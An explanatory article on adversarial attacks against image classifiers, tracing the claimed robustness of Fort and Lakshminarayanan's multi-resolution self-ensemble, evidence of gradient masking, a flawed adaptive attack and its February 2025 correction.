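# Stanislav Fort on interpretable gradients as a sign of adversarial robustness

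## Adversarial attacks and what it means for a gradient to be interpretable

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, are the usual test case, and most have very little robustness. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published a classifier, the multi-resolution self-ensemble, that they believed had considerable robustness. Part of their evidence was that attacks on the model produced features people could recognise. Researchers who then used stronger attacks found the model much less robust than the paper had reported. The dispute raises the more general question of whether the appearance of an attack indicates how robust a model is.

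### Adversarial examples and the 8/255 bound

An adversarial example is an input deliberately and slightly changed so that a model misclassifies it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give the usual definition in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Given an image *x* of class *c*, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* such that the model's top answer for *x* + *δ* is no longer *c*.

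Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and aeroplanes. Each picture is only 32 pixels square and consists of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for every pixel. An attack's changes usually count as "small" if no value moves by more than 8 steps, about 3% of the range, a limit written as 8/255. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each in whichever direction does the most damage. This kind of limit is called an L-infinity bound, and it caps the largest single change, however many values change.

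Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, their public leaderboard of robust models, adopted a limit of 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Such limits are meant to keep the correct label the same under every permitted change. As Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who can move every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can recognise.

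Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Clean accuracy is the same share with no attack. The two can differ widely. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

Strictly, an image counts as robust only if no permitted change fools the model, and in general nobody can check that. The number of permitted pictures around a single photograph is astronomical, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known, even for a network with one layer. Evaluators therefore count an image as robust when every attack they tried has failed on it, although a better attack might have succeeded. This makes measured robust accuracy an upper limit on the true figure, as long as the attacks stayed within the permitted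 changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while its defenders have to show that no attack can succeed.

### The attack loop

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the model's own gradients. Engineers normally compute gradients to adjust a network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The loss measures how wrong the model is about the correct class. This input gradient has one entry for each colour value, and together the entries give the direction in which changing the picture raises the loss most quickly.

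1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point inside the bound.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss.
3. Move every colour value a small fixed step up or down, according to the sign of its entry in the gradient.
4. Project back: if a value has strayed more than 8 steps from the original, reset it to the edge of the permitted range.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model gives a wrong answer or the attacker runs out of patience.

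In symbols, with *α* for the step size, *L* for the loss, *y* for the correct label and Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all the colour values, of each value's change times its gradient entry. If each change has the same cap, the sum is largest when every value moves by the full amount in the direction that raises the loss. The sign of the gradient entry gives that direction, so the attack uses only the sign. This also partly explains why such faint changes work, since three thousand small effects add up.

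The loop is quick against an undefended network. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025), the attack needed a median of three steps per image to fool a standard ImageNet model at 4/255. Some images take thousands of steps on defended models, so the measured robustness depends on how many steps the evaluator runs.

The best-established defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

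$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each training image, in practice by running PGD. The outer part adjusts the weights *θ* to reduce the loss on the changed images. Their CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At 8/255, the same model's accuracy fell as the attack got stronger, to 56.1% under a single large step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

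Models have improved a lot since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best of the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard at 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The average robust accuracy is 53.44%. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on clean images.

Those figures come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* so that different defences would face the same test. Two of the attacks are variants of PGD with automatic step sizes. Another looks for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, and the last, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the set on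 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, with a drop of more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test and did not claim that it was the strongest attack possible.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A model can also survive an attack because of gradient masking, which means that its gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that exist nearby. PGD then fails to find these examples, and the model looks more robust than it is.

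Some defences mask gradients by design. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes one called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture then makes the output jump, so the gradient is useless as a guide. The defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. In Croce and Hein's tests, the two PGD variants reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. This ordering is a warning sign, because an attacker with access to the gradients has strictly more information and should not do worse than one without.

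Masking can also be accidental. If a network's scores are very large, its confidence in the top class rounds to 100% and the gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found a model like this, and a failing attack on it worked once they divided all its scores by a constant, which leaves its decisions unchanged. Masking is not rare. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

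Randomness is another common source. Some classifiers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan's among them, add random noise to each picture before processing it. The gradient then comes out differently on every run, and any single one may be badly off. The remedy is expectation over transformation: the attacker runs the model *n* times on the same picture, with fresh randomness *r* each time, and follows the average,

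$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[f_r(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step for most of the randomised defences they tested. RobustBench excludes randomised models from its standard test, partly because the noise weakens ordinary attacks and partly because robust accuracy does not mean quite the same thing for a model whose output can vary between runs.

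An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test. Simple examples include averaging over the noise of a noisy model and replacing a component that spoils the gradients with a smoother one. Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they tested, even though the designers of nearly all of them had already done some adaptive evaluation. They used only known techniques, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated. A good AutoAttack score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for an unusual model than for a conventional one.

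### The same loop with a large bound

The changes described so far are too faint to notice. With the limit on their size raised or removed, the same loop shows what a model responds to. The attacker usually picks a target class, such as "cat", and changes the image to raise its cat score instead of moving it away from the correct label. The starting image can be a photograph of something else or plain grey.

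On an ordinary network, the cat score keeps rising, but the image looks like noise. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until standard networks were more than 90% confident of a class, and the images still looked like noise.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared the input gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks, displayed as images with only scaling and clipping. The gradients of standard networks had no pattern that a person could make out, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object. The researchers then ran PGD from test photographs with a bound much larger than the one used in training. This produced a grainy version of the original photograph on standard networks, but on robust networks features of another class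 emerged, often clearly enough that a person could take the result for a picture of that class. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge a partial precedent in the work of Ross and Doshi-Velez, who had seen something similar on digits and characters in networks trained with a penalty on the input gradient.

This property came to be called perceptually aligned gradients: a model has it if following its input gradients produces features that people associate with the target class. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) calls it a qualitative trait and judges it as Tsipras and colleagues did, by running an attack with a large perturbation bound and looking at the resulting image. A gradient is "interpretable" in this sense if people can recognise what following it produces, even if nobody understands how the model arrives at its answer.

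Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether this effect was specific to adversarial training. They used networks made robust by averaging the output over many noisy copies of the picture. The target class appeared there too, though the images often lacked overall coherence; one synthesised solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes. With more smoothing noise, which makes such a network more robust and less accurate, the attack tended to produce one whole object rather than scattered fragments.

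*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured alignment by comparing input gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which a picture becomes more like real data. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness only up to an intermediate level, then fell. Both very weakly robust and excessively robust models lacked aligned gradients.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

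All of this supports the claim that robust models have interpretable gradients, at least over a wide middle range. The dispute about Fort's classifier is about the converse, that models with interpretable gradients are robust. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested that classifier in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They accept the first claim for many robust models and add that "the converse is not necessarily true".

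Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that 10 out of 100 proposed defences are truly robust, and that 9 of those 10 have interpretable gradients. This doesn't tell us how many of the other 90 have them. If only one does, then nine out of ten models with interpretable gradients are robust, and interpretable gradients are excellent evidence of robustness. If 27 do, the proportion falls to one in four. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often fragile models have interpretable gradients, and the early experiments provided little information about that because their fragile models were mostly ordinary networks with ordinary training. A network of unusual design might have recognisable gradients because of its design, without being very robust.

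Geometry also explains why a recognizable image from a large-bound attack does not prove robustness. Robustness at 8/255 depends on every change to a picture within that bound, while a large-bound attack follows one path that lies mostly far outside it. If the path ends in something like a cat, the gradients evidently lead somewhere sensible over a long distance. But a different, meaningless change within the bound may still fool the model, in a direction that the gradient does not reveal.

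Tsipras and colleagues drew a cautious inference from pictures to robustness. Their robust networks had already withstood strong attacks, but one doubt was whether they had done so only because their gradients misled the attacker. Following those gradients changed the image in a meaningful way, so Tsipras and colleagues thought this explanation less likely. Treating the pictures as evidence of robustness in their own right is a bigger step. Some researchers think the evidence supports it. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), for example, describes earlier work as connecting robustness and perceptual alignment in both directions. In 2023, Ganz and colleagues asked whether perceptual alignment leads to robustness. A year later, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed their own version of the claim, the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which says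 that a model whose attacks typically look interpretable to people will also be robust.

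## Fort's argument that interpretable attacks go with robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), both then at Google DeepMind, stated the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis in *Ensemble everything everywhere*: "A model whose adversarial attacks typically look human-interpretable will also be adversarially robust." They treated it as a working assumption and tried to support it by building a classifier with both properties.

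### A mismatch between human and machine vision

The argument starts from the question of why adversarial examples exist. A person who recognises a cat is applying some rule that turns images into labels, but nobody can write that rule down, so engineers convey it to a network through thousands of fixed, labelled pictures. The trained network agrees with people on those pictures, on new ones and even on pictures with random noise added. Fort and Lakshminarayanan hypothesise that the network's rule still differs slightly from the human one. Random testing almost never finds the images where the two rules differ, but an attacker who searches for them finds them easily.

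On this view, an adversarial example is an image altered so that the network's answer changes but a person's does not. A network that could be fooled only by changes that also alter what people see would have no such examples. Changes within the 8/255 bound are supposed to leave a person's answer the same, so this network would be robust at that bound almost by definition.

It is difficult to show that interpretable attacks are the only ones that work, because researchers see just the changes that their attacks happened to find. The hypothesis is about what attacks "typically" look like. Fort and Lakshminarayanan were fairly careful, taking their recognisable images to suggest that noise-like attacks on the model were at least much harder to find. But gradient masking also makes adversarial examples harder to find, without removing any of them. Fort (2024) went further in *Adversariální útoky*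 ("Adversarial Attacks"), a talk he gave in Prague that October, where one slide states in Czech that interpretable attacks are the only ones that work.

The paper's hypothesis infers robustness from interpretable attacks, but a caption under some of the images also describes the interpretable attacks as a side effect of robustness. The caption's claim is better supported, and the images would fit it just as well.

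Fort set out the mismatch argument for a wider audience in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision*, on 29 August 2024. He mainly argues that attacks on vision models are a small version of the problem of aligning AI with human values. In both cases, engineers are trying to convey something implicit in human brains, and good behaviour on average does not rule out rare failures that a motivated attacker can find. He compares adversarial training, which patches such failures one at a time, to the guardrails on chatbots that users routinely get around. He mentions interpretability in only one clause, in a list of the paper's results, saying that it came "for free". The post links to a thread on X explaining the paper.

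Fort also says in the post that he believes human vision has no comparable weakness, and that no small change to a picture of a cat would make a person see a rocket. There is some evidence against this, since adversarial images can partly fool people who see them for only a few hundredths of a second. Fort and Lakshminarayanan speculate that such a glimpse is like the single frame an ordinary network gets, and that people correct the error when they look longer. This is one reason they designed a classifier that receives several versions of each picture at once.

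### The multi-resolution self-ensemble

The model begins with a 32-pixel CIFAR image and makes copies at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels square. It scales the smaller copies back up to full size, which blurs them, and stacks all four, so the network receives twelve colour channels instead of three. Each copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan modelled the shifts on microsaccades, the tiny involuntary movements of the human eye. The paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is roughly three to six times the 8/255 change allowed to an attacker.

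The coarse copies should make an attack harder to hide. The 4×4-pixel copy contains 48 numbers, against 3,072 in the original, and each of its cells summarises a block of 64 pixels. Fine speckle largely cancels out within a block, so a change has to push a whole region the same way to have much effect on this copy. But fine speckle still reaches the network through the full-resolution copy. How much weight the network gives to each copy depends on training.

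Most of the experiments used ResNet152, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet. Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced its first and last layers and trained it further on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was critical for robustness. Networks trained at high rates could still reach good clean accuracy, but only those trained at low rates also became robust. Robust accuracy peaked early in training and then declined.

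For the second part of the design, the self-ensemble, Fort and Lakshminarayanan froze the network and trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations, so that every layer produces its own class scores, or logits. They had noticed that an attack on the network's final answer barely affects most earlier layers. When they attacked 128 images at 8/255 to fool a ResNet152 without the multi-resolution input, the probability of the attacker's target class rose only in the very last layers, and classifiers on the earlier layers mostly kept giving the original class. They then attacked individual layers and found that the layers fell roughly into three groups, early, middle and late. Attacks on layers in one group did little damage to the other two.

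These experiments show that an attack on one layer does not automatically fool the others, but they don't measure how hard it is for an attacker to fool all the layers deliberately.

### How CrossMax combines the layers

The usual way to combine several classifiers is to average their logits. An attacker can exploit this by pushing a single classifier to an extreme score that outweighs the rest. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted a rule that limits the influence of any one overconfident classifier, and took the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

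Write $Z_{lc}$ for the logit that layer *l* gives to class *c*. CrossMax has three steps:

1. In each layer, subtract that layer's highest logit from all its logits: $\hat{Z}_{lc} = Z_{lc} - \max_{c'} Z_{lc'}$. This stops a layer from dominating because its scores are high across the board.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that the class now has in any layer: $\tilde{Z}_{lc} = \hat{Z}_{lc} - \max_{l'} \hat{Z}_{l'c}$. A class then has to do well consistently, because one outstanding layer no longer helps it.
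3. For each class, take the median over the layers, and choose the class with the highest result.

In an example with three layers and three classes, the first two layers rank class 1 highest, and the third predicts class 2 with extremely high confidence, as it might after an attack.

| | Original logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (5, 1, 0) | (0, −4, −5) | (0, −4, −1) |
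| Layer 2 | (4, 2, 0) | (0, −2, −4) | (0, −2, 0) |
| Layer 3 | (0, 9, 1) | (−9, 0, −8) | (−9, 0, −4) |
| Combined | mean: (3, 4, 0.33) | | median: (0, −2, −1) |

The mean picks class 2 because of the single 9. CrossMax picks class 1.

The example does not show why the subtractions are needed, since a plain median of the original logits would also have picked class 1, but an experiment on ten separately trained networks does. The ensemble's robust accuracy at 4/255 was 22% with both subtractions in the order above, 4% with neither or only the first, and zero with only the second or with the order reversed.

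Early layers classify much less accurately than late ones, so for layers of the same network Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the median with the third-highest score. After the two subtractions, no score is above zero, and a class that ranks first in a layer scores exactly zero there. If the correct class still ranks first in three layers, its combined score is zero and no other class can beat it. To win outright, an attack must therefore keep the correct class out of first place in all but two layers, although some of the early layers may have been wrong already. The attacker can force a tie much more easily, by getting the target class into first place in three layers. "Fooling every layer at once" is a fair description of an outright win but exaggerates what a tie requires.

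Fort and Lakshminarayanan think this also explains the recognisable images. Early layers of a vision network respond mainly to edges, later ones to textures and patterns, and the last ones to parts of objects and whole objects. An attacker who wants to turn a dog into a car has to supply edges, textures and shapes that all suggest a car, in the coarse copies as well as the sharp one. A change that does all this should look something like a car to a person. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that each layer's classifier relies on features that people would also associate with the class. If meaningless patterns can fool some of the layers, an attacker may be able to combine patterns that fool many layers together.

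### The images

In the paper's most striking examples, Fort and Lakshminarayanan started with CIFAR-100 test photographs and took 400 gradient steps towards a chosen class, with changes of up to 128/255. A pear became two apples when the attack drew an edge down the middle. A cloud became a mountain, and its white became snow. An elephant turned green and spiky and passed for a dinosaur.

That limit is sixteen times the usual one, so the pictures reveal very little about which changes fool the model within 8/255.

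In another set, the attack started from a plain grey image and ran for 400 steps towards each of the 100 classes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan printed four results per class to show that they had not picked the best ones. For two classes, apple and girl, they ran the same procedure on two other networks. A standard ResNet152 produced noise, and the best adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model of the time produced what they called suggestive patterns but not real images. All three networks classified the apple from Fort and Lakshminarayanan's model as an apple, but the apples from the other two were each classified as an apple only by the network that produced them.

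This comparison may count against the hypothesis, because the less robust model may have produced the more recognisable images. The captions attribute the grey-start images to the multi-resolution ResNet152 and do not mention the self-ensemble. If that means the network without its layer classifiers, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 in the paper's tables was 25%, or 37.5% after some adversarial training, compared with 42.67% for the adversarially trained model in the comparison.

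Other examples came from attacks designed to cause mistakes. AutoAttack at 64/255, eight times the usual limit, turned a bicycle into a snake by reusing parts of the frame as the snake's body. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also show six successful attacks on their most robust model, which combines three self-ensembles. In one, a crab whose body resembled a mushroom cap gained a stalk, and the model went from 90% confidence in "crab" to 40% in "mushroom". In another, shading made a blurry ray look like a small furry animal, and the model went from 90% confidence in "ray" to 30% in "shrew". The paper does not give a bound for these six attacks. They may well be within 8/255, since the paper singles out the bicycle as a much larger change, and if so they are the most relevant pictures in the paper. But there are only six, and readers may see the resemblances partly because they already know the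 model's answer.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a lecture at EPFL in November 2024 where Fort showed the audience two attacked images. The model classified one, originally a house, as a road and the other, originally a sea, as a mountain. Both changes were within 8/255. Given a short list of classes, the audience overwhelmingly agreed with the model. Fort concluded that some "successful" attacks really change what is in the picture, and that researchers may need to stop counting every changed answer within 8/255 as a failure.

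The demonstration shows that a change of 8/255 can affect how people see a picture, at least when the picture is tiny and ambiguous. However, Fort gives no vote counts and does not report how people labelled the unaltered images from the same list. He says that such attacks affected human perception "not infrequently", but does not say how often an attack fooled only the model.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues disputed the model's robustness in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), but they described its perceptually aligned gradients as persuasive evidence at first sight, perhaps more convincing than its resistance to standard attacks.

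### The claimed robust accuracies

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three self-ensembles and reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, measured with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models. A little adversarial training, in which each attack was a single gradient step, raised these figures to about 78% and 51%. A single self-ensemble without adversarial training reached 53% on CIFAR-10 and 46% on CIFAR-100.

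| Dataset | Adversarial training | Test images | "Adv acc" | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 128 | 71.88% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Light | 128 | 78.13% | 73.44% | 72.65% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 512 | 48.16% | 40.63% | 37.32% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Light | 512 | 51.28% | 44.60% | 43.04% | 42.67% |

If these numbers were right, the model came close to the best results of adversarial training without using it. Specialists had spent years getting that method to about 74% on CIFAR-10. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described their approach as using no extra data, although the ResNet152 was pretrained on ImageNet. To show that the effect did not depend on pretraining, they trained a smaller network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and reported 64%.

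The CIFAR-10 samples are small. A score of 71.88% is 92 images out of 128, and chance could move it seven or eight percentage points either way, so neither CIFAR-10 result is clearly different from the best rival's. The paper ranks the 72% model third on the RobustBench leaderboard, but that ranking is unofficial because Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers.

A bigger uncertainty is that the paper does not define its three accuracy columns. The headline claims use "Adv acc", the highest of the three. The other two are named after the two attacks in this version of AutoAttack, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, and seem to show the accuracy that remains after each successive attack. An example in RobustBench's documentation shows AutoAttack printing the robust accuracy that remains after an attack, and in every row of the paper's tables the APGD-DLR figure is no higher than the APGD-CE figure.

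"Adv acc" is then probably the accuracy when the model classifies the attacked images again. For an ordinary network, this would match the last running total. A model with random noise can get some of the images right on the second try, because AutoAttack counts an image as broken after one wrong answer, which may have been due to the noise. *AutoAttackFix* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests each candidate 20 times and keeps the one that lowers accuracy most. This raised the attack's success rate by up to ten percentage points.

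On this reading, whether the models beat their best rivals depends heavily on which column is used. The CIFAR-100 model without adversarial training is more than five points above its rival by "Adv acc", but more than five points below it by the last running total. By that total, the versions with adversarial training are within about one point of their rivals. Neither measure is ideal, because the running total counts one unlucky draw as a failure, while "Adv acc" gives the model a second chance against images that the attacker never checked for reliability.

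All these figures come from AutoAttack, with no attack designed for this model. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did consider whether CrossMax might be masking gradients. They thought it unlikely because a self-ensemble kept much of its robust accuracy when they replaced the final step with a plain mean.

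## How much robustness stronger attacks found

Two groups of specialists disputed these figures. Christian Schlarmann, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein did so in a public comment on OpenReview, a website where researchers discuss conference submissions. Croce and Hein had designed AutoAttack, the test that produced the high scores. In November 2024 Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argued in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence was not robust. In their view, the model's randomness and its way of combining layers masked its gradients, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples that a better attack could find.

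### Evidence of gradient masking

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had anticipated this objection with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They varied the rule that combined the layers of a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training. Robust accuracy was 57.81% with both of CrossMax's subtractions and the second-highest score for each class as the final step. It fell to 39.06% when they replaced the final step with a mean, and a mean without the subtractions gave 40.62%. They reasoned that if picking one ranked score had been masking the gradients, removing that step should have made robust accuracy collapse.

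The ablation makes it less likely that the final step alone explains the high scores. But every version still had the random noise and shifts, and if those were hiding the gradients, every version would look robust. The test also seems to have used only 64 images, since all the percentages are multiples of 1/64.

Zhang and colleagues looked for masking more directly. They plotted how the loss changes as a picture moves a short distance from its starting point, and found a surface full of spikes. PGD depends on the slope of the loss, but on such a surface the slope at one point is a poor predictor of the loss a small step away.

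Their other check was a unit test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The tester slightly modifies the network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example, then runs the attack. A sound attack should succeed nearly every time, but this one succeeded only 60% of the time. An attack that misses two guaranteed examples in five could make a completely fragile model appear to have a robust accuracy of about 40%. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen earlier defences also failed this test, while the stronger attacks that broke those defences passed.

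These two results are better evidence than the ablation because they concern how well the attack finds adversarial examples that exist. The ablation only compared scores from the same kind of attack.

### How noise and CrossMax hide the gradient

The noise weakens PGD at its sign step. If a gradient entry's true average is small compared with its variation between runs, its sign in a single run is nearly random. Averaging helps, but halving the remaining error takes four times as many runs. AutoAttack's version for randomised models averages 20 runs, which may be too few for a model this noisy.

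CrossMax causes a different problem, which is visible in its formula. Write $\hat{Z}_{lc}$ for the score that layer *l* gives to class *c* after the first subtraction, and sort the layers from the highest score for that class to the lowest. The self-ensemble's final score for the class is then

$$Y_c = \hat{Z}_{(3)c} - \hat{Z}_{(1)c},$$

the third-highest score minus the highest. Only two layers enter the formula at any moment, so the gradient of a class's score carries no information about the others.

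If the correct class ranks first in three layers, both terms are exactly zero, and they stay at zero when the picture changes very slightly. The gradient of the correct class's score is therefore also zero, so it gives an attacker no direction for lowering that score.

The attacker can still try to raise a wrong class, but the gradient can then point the wrong way. The score $Y_c$ is a gap between two layers, and one way to close it is to lower the class in the layer where it scores highest. This raises $Y_c$ but undoes progress towards the goal of getting the wrong class into first place in several layers.

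When the order of the layers changes, the gradient switches to a different layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan counted this as a strength, calling it a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker". The switching does hinder an attacker who follows gradients, but it does so whether or not adversarial examples exist nearby.

An adaptive attacker can average over more runs and compute gradients through a plain mean instead of CrossMax, then test the resulting images on the real model.

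### A more extreme case

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) showed that AutoAttack can be wrong by a very wide margin. They built a model by putting a small image-denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They froze the classifier and trained the denoising network on attacked images for at most one pass through the data, at a very low learning rate. Nothing in this design obviously blocks gradients.

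On CIFAR-10, one such model had 91% clean accuracy and kept 88% under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks reduced its accuracy to 75%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 1%. The front end returned pictures almost unchanged, so Boytsov and colleagues could also compute gradients for the classifier alone. That attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

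Square Attack had exposed the masking, but a little randomness made it much less effective. Boytsov and colleagues trained three of these models and picked one at random to answer each query. Accuracy under Square Attack rose from 1% to 74%, but accuracy under the attack that bypassed the front end was still only 3%. In their most extreme example, where the classifiers behind the front ends had some adversarial training, the random ensemble was 90.8% accurate under AutoAttack's randomised version plus Square Attack. An adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 18.2%.

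For their headline figures, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the randomised version of AutoAttack, which contains only gradient attacks. They also ran the full set of four attacks, including Square Attack, during development, but Boytsov and colleagues show that Square Attack is a poor safeguard for a randomised model. Both teams also obtained their apparently robust models with low learning rates and short training, though this may be a coincidence, since the architectures have little in common.

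Randomness does not always defeat AutoAttack. When Boytsov and colleagues built random ensembles from three different adversarially trained networks, without the front ends, accuracy under AutoAttack was between 29% and 47%, slightly below the individual networks' average under PGD. Their work shows that an unusual randomised model can score 70% or even 90% under AutoAttack and have very little robustness, but it does not settle how robust Fort's model is. Finding that out requires attacking the model itself.

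### The faulty attack and its correction

In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues incorrectly reported that an adaptive attack cut robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100.

Fort could not reproduce them with his own code, which tracked the size of every change. He examined the attackers' private code and found the mistake. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each building on the last. Within a round, the code correctly kept every colour value within 8 steps of the picture that round started from. But each new round treated the altered picture as the original, so the total permitted change grew with each round. Fort measured the largest change as 8 steps out of 255 after the first round, 15.8 after the second, 23.6 after the third and about 30.5 after the fourth.

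At that rate, 20 rounds allow a change of up to 160/255, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. Fort's note includes one of the resulting images, which was changed by about 83/255 and is obviously damaged. The 4% and 1% therefore don't measure robustness at 8/255.

Zhang agreed with Fort's diagnosis by email on 10 December 2024. Two days later, Tramèr publicly acknowledged the error, calling it "an unfortunate mistake". In February 2025, the two groups of critics jointly published a corrected version under a more neutral title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

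| Stage of the evaluation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 62% | 48% |
| Adaptive attack before the faulty steps | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Final result, November 2024 (bound exceeded) | 4% | 1% |
| Final result, February 2025 (bound respected) | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The second row matters most for judging the error because it shows that the attack had removed more than half of the starting robust accuracy on both datasets before it reached the steps with the bug. Fort was right that the published numbers were invalid, and the correction raised the CIFAR-100 result from 1% to 13.6%, but the corrected results still did not support the original claim.

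### What is left

The corrected figures come from 100 test images, so chance alone could move either by six or seven percentage points. It would therefore be unwise to read anything into the harder dataset's higher score.

On CIFAR-10, a program that ignores the picture and always answers "cat" is right 10% of the time under any attack. A robust accuracy of 10.9% is indistinguishable from this. On CIFAR-100 such a program scores 1%, so 13.6% is clearly better. But 13.6% is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and it is less than a third of the 42.67% that the best adversarially trained model had reached under AutoAttack when Fort and Lakshminarayanan published.

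Fort's main remaining objection is that the critics tested the wrong model. They used a version he had released as a quick demonstration in a public notebook, and he describes it as significantly weaker than the models in the paper. In his January 2025 note, he reports that a self-ensemble using all 54 layers of a ResNet152 had a robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under his own adaptive attack, within the 8/255 bound.

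This is a fair objection, and the stronger model may well be more robust than the demonstration model. But Fort calls the figure preliminary and does not give the number of test images. The 2024 paper reported 46% for a single self-ensemble on CIFAR-100, and a true value near 20% would be less than half of that. By Fort's own measurement, AutoAttack had probably overstated the model's robustness by a wide margin. He and his critics still disagree about whether the remaining robustness is closer to 14% or somewhere above 20%, but they measured different models.

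No independent group appears to have published an adaptive attack on the paper's most robust models, which combine three self-ensembles and had light adversarial training. This is a bigger gap in the evidence. The models would probably lose much of their reported robust accuracy of 51% on CIFAR-100 and 78% on CIFAR-10 under such an attack, because they use the same noise and combining rule, but nobody has shown how much.

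### Do successful attacks change what people see?

Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. His evidence was the demonstration at EPFL, where the audience chose from a short list of classes and mostly agreed with the model about two attacked pictures.

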